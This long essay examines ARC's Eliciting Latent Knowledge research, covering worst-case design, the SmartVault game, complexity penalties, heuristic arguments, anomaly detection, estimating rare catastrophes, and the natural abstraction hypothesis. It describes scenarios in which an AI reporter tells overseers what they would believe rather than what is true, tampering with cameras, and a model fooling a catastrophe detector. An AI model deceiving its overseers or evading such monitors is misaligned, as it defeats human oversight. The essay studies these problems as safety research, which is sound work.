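People who think disaster is less likely than not should therefore work on worlds worse than they expect, and people who think it more likely than not should work on worlds better than they expect. Shlegeris finds the advice to work on better worlds in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group he co-founded. The security expert in the dialogue doesn't think it's worth her time to make small improvements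 to a careless project that will almost certainly fail. Pope puts the chance of doom at around 5%, so by this argument he has more reason than Yudkowsky to study alien ontologies.

The slope has to be weighted by probability, because alien ontologies may be unlikely. Suppose a researcher gives them a 10% chance. She expects a 95% chance of success if the predictor's ontology is familiar, where the slope is 0.0475, and a 50% chance if it is alien, where the slope is 0.25. The weighted slopes are 0.043 for the familiar case and 0.025 for the alien one, so she should still put her effort into the familiar case. Work on the alien case becomes more valuable once she thinks it is more than about 16% likely.

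If the researcher expected only a 1% chance of success against the worst alien ontologies, designing for them wouldn't become the better choice until she thought them about 83% likely. The argument therefore favours designing for ontologies that are strange enough to cause trouble but still leave some hope of success. It gives little support for pursuing small advances against the very worst ones.

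The slope measures only the value of a small improvement, so it doesn't show how much a breakthrough would be worth. A method that raised the chance of success from 1% to 99% would be very valuable, and ARC seems to be hoping for something like this. Christiano and colleagues call their goal ambitious and think achieving it would "change the landscape for alignment research".

I find less in the two remaining reasons.

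Shlegeris's example of the many small risks is a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He thinks this is unlikely, but guesses that there are a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 0.5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%. The probabilities of strange ontologies can't be combined this simply, because the ontologies may share a cause, such as alien concepts forecasting better than ours. His argument also supports fixing many small problems one at a time, whereas ARC wants a single method that handles them all.

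The planning fallacy, a point Shlegeris credits to a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, is a reason to distrust both people who expect networks to be easy to read and people who expect to find a universal method soon. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

### What cryptographers assume

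The argument from generality doesn't require alien ontologies to be likely. Shlegeris explains it by comparison with cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. This assumption was convenient even if eavesdropping was rare, because they would either find a method that also works in every milder situation or learn that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

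For ontologies, the argument would go like this:

1. A method that works for every plausible ontology works for whichever one training returns.
2. Such a method may exist, at a cost developers would accept.
3. Therefore, it is worth looking for one before anyone knows which ontologies are likely.

The first premise is true by definition, but it is less useful in practice than its counterpart in cryptography. An eavesdropper who reads everything is at least as dangerous as one who reads only some messages, so one pessimistic case can stand in for all the milder ones. Ontologies can't be ranked this way, because a method that works on a Bayes net may fail on a messy collection of heuristics, even if the heuristics use more familiar concepts. If Christiano and colleagues solved the Bayes net case, they would go on to messier systems.

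People can reasonably disagree about the second premise. Shlegeris's reply to someone who calls the assumption far-fetched depends partly on nobody having yet convinced him that it makes the problem impossible. Christiano once guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of an AI deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction. He relied partly on the intuition that if code he wrote began searching for ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake. By contrast, he said that if someone asked him for a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?"

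Generality is therefore a reason to look for a universal method while there is some hope of finding one, but not to discard a method that handles only the likely ontologies, since such a method might be the best anyone can do.

Christiano compared his stories about failure to the early days of modern cryptography, when people told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into precise definitions of security. This comparison made Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, much more pessimistic, and he asked why it hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs", like the security proofs of cryptography, before letting a system become potentially superintelligent. He asked what Christiano would do if such proofs seemed infeasible, or if nobody could be very confident in their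 definitions and assumptions.

Christiano answered that theorists usually find it easy to describe possible attacks on practical systems, and that most failures happen because people give security a low priority. He expected that a layperson with a theoretical background could quickly think of attacks that a typical security proof doesn't rule out. On this view, the proofs didn't cover everything in the real systems, which is less worrying than a flaw no theorist could have foreseen. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where the analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

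He also doubted the comparison, because alignment seemed to him more about not creating an adversary than about defeating one. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever can be proved, along with a good deal of testing. For example, researchers could make the training procedure as bad as possible while keeping the conditions that their safety argument relies on, and see whether the system still behaves well.

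Dai's doubt about definitions remains a problem for ELK. A proof that a reporter is honest would have to define the correct translation and the class of predictors the proof covers. If real predictors fell outside that class, the proof would fail in the way Christiano describes, by leaving out the attack that matters. Working on the worst case encourages people to define the class broadly, but can't show that it includes the predictors we will actually have.

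### The security mindset

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, popularised the phrase "security mindset" for the habit of looking at a system and seeing how it could fail. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) explains why this habit differs from ordinary caution. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of these make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might. Yudkowsky adds that the optimization matters more than the adversary, because it selects for the weird cases.

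This argument applies very well to the search over plans. It applies to the choice of ontology only if whatever makes a predictor forecast well also makes it hard to interpret. Otherwise, gradient descent is more like a source of random inputs, and a bad ontology can be rare enough to ignore.

Yudkowsky also makes an argument that doesn't depend on selection. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the password file, so she encrypts it and hides the key. A programmer with the deeper skill doesn't want to assume that nobody can read the file. He stores only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can use to check a login but can't turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still can't log in. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that might improve itself very quickly. Its designers shouldn't have to guess how fast it will improve,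 because "the code should just never hurt you" whatever the speed.

Replacing the speed of improvement with the strangeness of the ontology gives something very like ARC's demand. But Yudkowsky recommends dropping an assumption "if you can find a design that's safe regardless". Hashing is such a design, and readers of the dialogue will already accept that one-way hashes exist, but it is an open question whether a comparable design exists for ontologies. Yudkowsky also grants that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so a method that assumes a familiar ontology might still be the safer choice if the assumption is well supported.

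His dialogue also gives a reason to doubt Pope's proposal that several models could check one another. In its example, protecting a password file with seven hidden keys is little safer than using one, because an attacker who has found a way to read two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Similarly, several reporters that all depend on the predictor keeping human concepts would probably fail together.

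Not every weakness justifies designing for the worst case. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a consultancy and seen how poorly large companies prevent fraud, wondered whether the companies were making a mistake, since fraud was a small share of their yearly costs and would have to grow a hundredfold to put them out of business. That is a good reason to tolerate fraud, but only while the losses stay small and visible. A reporter's error could be large and go undetected.

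Pope objects to applying intuitions from security to machine learning at all. He says that swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little harm, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. He adds that larger models are often more robust, which usually isn't true of larger secure systems. These examples show that networks tolerate accidental damage, but they are weaker evidence that networks tolerate damage selected by a search. Pope agrees that users who deliberately look for harmful prompts can get past a chatbot's training.

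His point about evidence is more troublesome for ARC. A security researcher who claims to have broken a system can usually demonstrate it, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a supposed break means anything. Pope's example is the "optimization demon", a self-reinforcing pattern that exploits flaws in a search to keep itself going. Somebody built a 16-dimensional example in which gradient descent produced one. Somebody else then tried 1,000 dimensions, still far fewer than in a real network, and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. People drew different conclusions from this, and they could disagree in the same way about whether training would produce the predictors in ARC's counterexamples.

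A commenter replied to Pope that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that people should ask of any alignment proposal what happens if the AI thinks about it. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back, though he accepted that a misaligned AI would, and that a security mindset would be appropriate in that case. The commenter agreed that training is neutral but pointed out that it is still a search for programs that score well. He thought most choices of data and loss function would lead to a misaligned program, so choosing them well requires a security mindset from the start.

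A Bayes net that only makes forecasts is enough to defeat the methods ARC examines, so ARC's test cases don't need a predictor that tries to mislead the reporter. If training did produce a predictor with reasons to hide what it knew, the objection about base rates would be somewhat weaker, because that predictor might arrange its own computation to mislead the reporter. Pope thinks gradient descent is unlikely to create an agent that manipulates its own training.

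The commenter's deeper worry was an "ontological collapse", in which meanings formed under one model of the world change under another. Pope replied that he didn't think this was a real issue, or at least not one that appropriate training data couldn't solve. That may be true where people can supply the data. But ARC's counterexamples concern facts that people can't feasibly label, so for those facts Pope's optimism depends on training preserving human concepts without labels.

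## What has worst-case research on this problem produced?

The worst-case assumption could be a good way to do research even if it poorly predicts what networks will look like. ARC has worked under it since 2021, long enough to compare its results with its hopes.

Christiano and colleagues claimed that, besides being fast because it is done on paper, the method let them use simple test cases, get clear failures, and study problems that existing models were too weak to exhibit. They suspected that designing an algorithm for the worst case might even be easier than designing one for practice, where researchers have to wait for results from messy experiments.

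Many machine-learning researchers had told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical alignment work lacks good feedback and has only a tenuous connection to real risks. The group shared many of these concerns, but thought their game gave them strong enough feedback to make real progress. That seems partly right, because a counterexample can eliminate a proposal, as a failed experiment can. But no move in the game confirms a proposal, and researchers who eliminate one don't learn whether it would have worked on the networks developers actually train.

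Worst-case research can rule out useful methods, as ARC's response to one reader's suggestion shows. The reader proposed adding a term to the predictor's loss that rewards a human-compatible ontology. A network with recognisable neurons for diamonds and robbers would then score better than one that people couldn't read. ARC replied that the best predictor might be the incomprehensible one, so a developer who skipped the extra term would end up with a better model. The idea might work in practice if the drop in performance were small and developers agreed to accept it, but ARC wasn't looking for a solution of that kind. If trained networks already use concepts close to ours, the extra term would barely reduce performance, and ARC's rules exclude a useful method.

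The bar may also be impossible to meet. Another reader asked whether ARC knew of any strategy that withstood every counterexample and failed only because it required too many resources. The answer was that one could train a model to predict what people would predict with help from AI, but this would give up superhuman ability. Nobody offered a method that kept superhuman ability, even one that needed an enormous amount of computation. Finding one would apparently have been major progress, so the difficulty didn't come only from ARC's requirement that methods be competitive.

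### Penalizing complex reporters

The game is easiest to follow on a proposal to penalize complexity. The builder trains the reporter to minimise

question-answering loss + *λ* × complexity

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty, and complexity is roughly the length of the reporter's description. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same question-answering loss, so training should favour whichever is simpler.

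The builder hopes this will be the translator, which only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The simulator needs a whole model of how people think the world works and a procedure for drawing inferences from it. The builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room, because the translator then needs very few definitions while the simulator still needs the whole human model.

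The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's length depends only on the human's net, so it stays the same. The translator's definitions may get longer, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how long they could become. Some invented numbers show how the penalty changes sides. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe:

| Length of one definition | Translator for 1,000 concepts | Translator for one concept | Which reporter the penalty favours |
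|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1 million bits | 1,000 bits | The translator in both cases |
| 100,000 bits | 100 million bits | 100,000 bits | The translator only if it answers one question |
| 100 million bits | 100 billion bits | 100 million bits | The simulator in both cases |

To produce this result, the breaker needs a predictor in which the definition of "diamond" is itself very long, not just a predictor that is large. Suppose a predictor has 10^13 variables, and one of them stands for the diamond's location. The translator can pick it out with a 44-bit label, because 2^44 is larger than 10^13. The penalty would therefore still work well for a huge predictor that kept our concepts as single variables.

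Such a predictor needn't be bizarre, though. In the Game of Life example, the definitions grow simply because the predictor tracks cells and the objects contain many of them. A network might also represent diamonds in a hundred thousand slightly different ways, depending on the lighting and the angle, each easy to understand. So someone who rejects the stranger kinds of alien ontology would still have to take this counterexample seriously.

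Penalties on other features of the reporter were harder for the breaker to defeat. A penalty on computation time might favour the translator, which can reuse the predictor's inferences, over the simulator, which has to make its own. To counter this, the breaker has to suppose that the human's inferences are fairly easy in every training example. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that would make those inferences hard enough, and left the idea open.

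They also considered penalizing reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late, since the predictor should work out that a thief took the diamond before it works out what the camera will show. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before what will happen to the diamond, so a reporter under pressure to answer early may learn to answer based on what people will believe. This counterexample needs a predictor so large that stopping early saves a lot of computation, but the predictor's concepts could be quite ordinary.

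### The odds in 2021 and the contest

Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core problem was finding any loss function that preferred the translator. By the end of their report, they believed that several of their penalties handled the simplest version of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones. Christiano, whose co-authors had different views, gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance that within a year they would see major progress that qualitatively changed their picture.

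The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited proposals from other people through a contest in January and February 2022. When ARC posted a counterexample to an idea, every later entry had to answer that counterexample as well as all the earlier ones. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

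ARC planned to publish the proposals together with their counterexamples, so winning a prize didn't mean that someone had solved the problem. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommends the contest because contestants only had to make one move and counter-move, instead of solving an overwhelming research problem. About a year after the report, a forum reader who called the ELK problem significant didn't know of any proposed solution, or at least any new one, that people had considered incredibly promising.

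No worst-case solution has appeared, in 2022 or since. Christiano gave ARC a 25% chance of making major progress, and whether it did depends on how one counts the work it did next.

### Heuristic arguments

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a paper on "formalizing the presumption of independence", which it described as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless someone can point out a connection. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from such assumptions. It is not a proof, and anyone can overturn it by identifying structure it left out.

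*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's programme in 2026, includes an example about estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A heuristic argument assumes that the two scores are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are independent, so its first estimate is zero. Suppose someone then checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. A pollster would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The heuristic estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004, because the argument still expects the unchecked numbers to average zero.

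Neural networks perform far better than anyone would predict by treating their parts as unrelated. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that there must be structural reasons for this, and that a heuristic argument could list them. ARC described its work on heuristic arguments as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check what programs do.

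### Noticing the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's plan for using these explanations on problems like ELK. In the SmartVault, it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner makes the cameras good enough that only deliberate tampering can fool them.
2. A search finds an explanation of why the camera shows a diamond during training, when the diamond really is there.
3. When a new plan leads to the same picture, a detector checks whether the picture still appears for the usual reason, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

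The plan avoids ontology mismatch because the detector only has to flag that the picture has a different cause. Nobody has to find the variables that represent the diamond or translate them into English, so it doesn't matter how strange they are. However, the owner gets a warning instead of a reporter that can answer questions.

"A different cause" may be too vague to be useful. If the owner installs a new lamp, the cause of the diamond's picture also changes slightly. A detector that flagged every new cause would be useless, so it would need some way to tell harmless causes, such as a lamp, from harmful ones, such as a thief. The Alignment Research Center researcher reports that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner". He can't begin to explain how it would work, and doubts that any of his colleagues can. In *Returning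 to ARC*, written in 2026 when he came back to run the organisation, Christiano gives a reason for the delay. He expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

### Competing with random samples

ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple safety scheme in which a detector labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and developers train the model to make catastrophic outputs as rare as possible. A clever model might fool the detector, which is much the same problem as ELK, and ARC leaves this to anomaly detection. The scheme also requires estimating how often catastrophes occur, which takes far too long with random samples if they are rare. Nearly all of ARC's recent results are about estimating frequencies.

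Understanding a network's structure can make this estimation much faster. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10^−18, so seeing one by running the model would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all.

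ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this idea. Let *M* be a network with weights *θ*, which takes a context *c* and a random input *x*. The principle is that for every network design there is an estimator *G*, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation *π*, no longer than the weights up to a constant factor. For every tolerance *ε*, the estimator takes about as long as 1/*ε*² runs of the network, and its error averaged over contexts satisfies:

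average of (*G* − true mean output)² ≤ *ε*² × average variance of the output

This is the error one would expect from 1/*ε*² random samples. The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, it must not extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, and the explanation suggests only that its average output is 0. If the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it should estimate the average as 100/2^*n*, not 1. If the output is always 1, ARC believes a short explanation for this exists, and the estimator must have that explanation before it can answer 1.

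This rule reflects a worry like the one behind the human simulator, that a model that behaves well on every input anyone has checked might behave differently elsewhere. But matching sampling would not be enough to catch rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability *p*, an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of *p*². The principle permits an error of *ε*² × *p*(1 − *p*), so always answering zero is good enough whenever *p* is below roughly *ε*². ARC is counting on an estimator that matches sampling in every case to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

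The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through the network. It describes the distribution of activity in each layer by its cumulants, which include averages, variances and correlations, as well as finer departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's approximate cumulants from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output.

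Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width *n* and fixed depth, this method can be faster than sampling by a factor of *n* when the permitted error is small enough. The proof covers only some kinds of unit. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the events became rarer. ARC has also matched sampling on several mathematical problems that don't involve networks, such as random halfspace intersections and random permanents.

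A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. In 2025, *Competing with sampling* reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for a network with one hidden layer in which training had changed only the last set of weights. Such a network is still very different from a predictor with its own concepts, whether human or alien.

### Does ARC still assume the worst?

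ARC has become more pessimistic in one respect, and now believes that networks generally contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully. It allows an explanation to be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, because another algorithm will read it. ARC still does not assume that networks share our concepts, and its main principle covers every possible setting of the weights.

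The Alignment Research Center has relaxed the worst-case demand elsewhere, partly because of an expected limit on what a finished network can reveal. Most cryptographers believe that any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer of the finished code learns anything beyond what the program does. The center therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it enters the weights. In 2021, a builder could use the training process to argue that a scenario was implausible. A record of training is now part of the method itself, so the method may not work on a finished network of unknown origin.

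*Competing with sampling* states a version of the principle for this purpose, under which every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and takes about as long. This could double the cost of training. ARC considers that well worth it to avoid catastrophe, though in 2021 it wanted to add only a little to the cost.

This version also averages error over the random choices made in training. If the output's variance is about the same in every run, the estimate can be wrong by a full standard deviation in a fraction *ε*² of runs, or 1 in 10,000 when *ε* is 0.01. Under the 2021 rules, a plausible story about that one run would have defeated the method. ARC has therefore partly conceded the objection that what matters is how common bad predictors are, though it still wants the bound on average error to hold for any training algorithm, including one that favours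 strange concepts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also trying to turn worst cases into average ones. Its best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression, such as a short program that would produce weights like the model's. Weights that look bizarre among all possible weights might be typical of that program's output, so an estimator designed for typical cases could handle them. An ARC researcher says this part of the plan is half-baked. ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and he thinks continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

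People outside ARC have mostly commented on the change in goal. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls that ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* praises the newer work for trying to give mechanistic interpretability a clear target. In the original game an algorithm could only fail on paper, but under the sampling goal it can also succeed in an experiment. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, published a sequence of posts on the obstacles to its agenda before most of the recent progress.

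In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance that a solution to worst-case ELK was possible at all, with no deadline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

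He still considers ARC's work the most promising single backup plan, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. But he now thinks the large majority of alignment research should go into building scientific understanding, which he says he underrated in 2016, and only a little into fundamentally new methods. If ARC's bet fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

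## Does the world itself lead different learners to the same concepts?

A builder in ARC's game may dismiss a strange predictor by arguing that training would never produce it. The broadest such argument would be that the world leads every capable learner to roughly the concepts people have, whatever the learner's design. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this claim the natural abstraction hypothesis and thinks it is mostly true. He and David Lorell have proved a theorem that supports part of it.

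### Three claims in one hypothesis

Abstraction, according to Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, usually means summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but an engineer who wants to know how hard it will push on a piston needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. The hypothesis combines three claims:

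1. The world permits such summaries, because the information that matters at a distance is usually much smaller than the thing it describes.
2. Learners with many different internal designs arrive at roughly the same summaries.
3. Most human concepts are among them.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world might permit good summaries that only some learners find, or most learners might agree on a set of summaries that leaves out many of ours. A builder can rely on the predictor having a concept of a diamond only if all three claims are true.

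Wentworth defends the first claim by pointing out that science could hardly work otherwise. For example, an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without knowing where its rocks are. For the other claims, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to babies, who can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning from all the conceivable ones, so a baby must have picked out the likely candidates before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but they may do so because their brains are similar, in which case a different kind of learner might not share them.

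A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that introduced Wentworth's project, argued the opposite. The commenter noted that people in different languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though their brains are almost identical, and concluded that an AI with a different design should differ from us much more. The observation is right, but it may not matter much for eliciting knowledge. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn to use them correctly in an afternoon. A reporter only needs concepts it can translate, even if the predictor categorizes things differently.

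Eliciting latent knowledge also requires fewer shared concepts than some people hope for. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the idea's implications, suggests that a very strong version might give us "alignment by default", but a version that covered diamonds, rooms and thieves would be enough for the SmartVault's owner.

### When one model's variable settles another's

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two models can make identical predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can be sure of a translation between two such models. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, *X₁* and *X₂*. They assign the same probabilities to every outcome for the observables, but each explains them with their own hidden variable, called a latent. Alice wants a guarantee that, whatever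 latent Bob uses, hers is a function of it, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

A latent *Λ* mediates between the observables if they are independent given its value:

*P*(*X₁*, *X₂* | *Λ*) = *P*(*X₁* | *Λ*) × *P*(*X₂* | *Λ*)

Everything that *X₁* reveals about *X₂* then goes through *Λ*. A latent is redundant if either observable is enough to work it out, which means that there are functions *f₁* and *f₂* such that:

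*Λ* = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if you can work out its value from any of several parts of a system and, once you know that value, learn nothing more about one part by studying another. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure the same temperature in a small chunk from either end of the container, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

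A bent coin works the same way. Let *X₁* be the first 500 of 1,000 flips and *X₂* the last 500. The coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, mediates between the two halves because the flips are independent once you know the bias. It is also nearly redundant, since either half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of about 0.02. If somebody's sneeze knocked the coin over on flip 212, the last 500 flips would not depend on the sneeze, so it would not be redundant. A model could leave it out and still explain everything the two halves have in common.

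The result depends on how one divides the world into observables. If every flip counted as a separate observable, a single flip would have to reveal the bias, which it can't. Wentworth and Lorell likewise advise dividing 1,000 die rolls into two groups of 500, which should give a much tighter result than treating each roll separately. So Alice and Bob have to agree on a division before the theorem applies to them.

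The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. If *Λ* is a mediator, then *X₁* and *X₂* are independent given any value of *Λ*, and so are *f₁*(*X₁*) and *f₂*(*X₂*). But both of these quantities equal the redundant latent *Λ′*, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of *Λ* allows only one value of *Λ′*, which makes *Λ′* a function of *Λ*.

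Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents use latents that mediate, since a good model should explain why its observables are related. Under this assumption, Alice gets her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" follows from the argument above. For the "only if", they note that Bob may use the raw data *X₁* as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once you know *X₁*, learning *X₂* adds no information about it. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X₁* and, by the same reasoning, of *X₂*, which is what redundancy means.

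If Alice is the human and Bob is the predictor, this is the direction a reporter needs. The human concept has to be natural, but the predictor's variables can be arbitrarily foreign as long as they mediate. The predictor may also have concepts that people can't express, but the reporter doesn't have to translate those. A particular human concept doesn't even have to mediate, because the argument that a mediator determines it uses only its redundancy.

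Few concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let *ε_med* be the error in mediation, and suppose that either observable leaves at most *ε_red* bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent. Then the mediator leaves at most this much:

*ε_med* + 2*ε_red*

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the winner, the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts out thinking every bias equally likely. The two batches usually have the same winner unless the coin is almost fair, so seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the other. The flips are independent given the bias, so *ε_med* is zero. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits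 of uncertainty about Carol's winner.

### Testing the theorem on the diamond

Suppose the two observables are the feeds from cameras on opposite walls of the SmartVault. If thieves always carry the diamond off in plain view, each feed shows whether it is still there. The diamond's presence is then redundant, so a predictor whose variables explain why the feeds agree must have variables that determine whether the diamond is there. If a thief can replace one camera's feed with old footage, that feed no longer reliably shows whether the diamond is there, and the guarantee no longer applies.

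The problem is worse if a thief can leave a perfect fake, because then neither feed shows whether the real diamond is there. Both feeds still show whether something on the pedestal looks like a diamond. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation of the appearance, which is what the human simulator reports, but not of whether the real diamond is there, which the owner cares about.

Other observables might restore the guarantee. A laboratory test of the stone on the pedestal might be enough to show that the diamond was stolen, and so might a search of the thief's house. Physical events usually leave many such records, which is a good reason to think that most facts about diamonds are redundant somewhere in the world. But the theorem only covers observables that both agents predict, and the SmartVault's predictor forecasts camera footage. ARC's contest rules also permit tampering that leaves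 no records.

Suppose the fake is perfect except for a flicker in one frame from one camera, and the predictor infers the theft from that flicker. As with the sneeze on flip 212, redundancy fails, because nothing in the other feed would reveal the theft. A translation may still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one, because a different model could explain everything the feeds share without representing the theft.

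A less obvious weakness of the approximate version is that it barely registers rare events. If thefts happen once in 1,000 nights, the total uncertainty about whether one happened tonight is only about 0.011 bits. A theft that left no trace would therefore count as redundant to within 0.011 bits, a much smaller error than the one in Carol's example. By the theorem, the predictor's variables would then leave at most 0.023 bits of uncertainty about the theft. But this bound holds for any variables, even ones unrelated to the diamond, since there were only 0.011 bits to begin with. ARC's matching sampling principle has a similar gap for rare catastrophes. The gap is serious here too, because the search over plans may select exactly the nights on which a translation that is good on average goes wrong.

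The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also weakest where the owner most needs help. He and the predictor may agree about footage of a quiet night, but they probably won't agree about the result of a plan too complicated for him to follow. He trained the predictor because it forecasts such plans better than he can. Wentworth and Lorell let the agents disagree about other observables, and a rule in their appendix for comparing nearby probability distributions suggests that small disagreements would do little harm. But a predictor that far surpasses people might have large disagreements with them.

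### A translation nobody can find

Even where the theorem applies in full, it guarantees only that a function exists. Bob could scramble the raw data *X₁* with a lossless cipher. The scrambled data would still mediate, so Alice's latent would still be a function of it, but computing that function would require breaking the cipher. Entropy and similar measures of information don't measure the work needed to extract it. Training is unlikely to produce such a wasteful predictor, but translating the Game of Life predictor, which isn't wasteful, involves a milder form of the same difficulty.

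So the theorem proves that a correct translation exists, which ARC had already granted. To answer the breaker, a builder would also need a limit on the translation's length or running time. Wentworth and Lorell don't offer one, and they acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents".

They do give informal reasons to expect that learners will represent natural latents directly. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should tend to send the natural latent through it. It also contains the most information that a redundant latent can, so a system that mustn't depend too heavily on any one input should tend to keep track of the natural latent. If the predictor did store such a latent as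 a separate variable, translation could be very easy. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so if Alice's has two possible values, there are only two ways to match them with Bob's.

These reasons are plausible, but they only describe tendencies. The pressure from a narrow channel presumably weakens as the channel gets wider, and a large network can carry a lot of detail. The theorem also falls well short of establishing the hypothesis's second claim, because raw data can determine a quantity without representing it. For example, a file that lists the speed of every molecule in a gas determines the temperature, even though nothing in the file represents temperature.

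In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a related attempt, such a file does count as a bad way to organise information. The theory can be pictured as a notebook in which each entry is labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and the notebook is better the less one has to read to answer them. The coin's bias belongs under both halves of the flips, and the sneeze only under the first half. Someone who filed all of the first 500 flips under both halves would have to read a great deal of irrelevant material to answer questions about the last 500. Eisenstat proves that two notebooks that both come close to the least possible reading must file approximately the same information under the same labels. This result is closer to what a builder needs, because it concerns how efficient learners organise what they know. But reading is again measured by the amount of information, so an entry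 written in cipher counts the same as one in plain English.

### Electrons, effort and values

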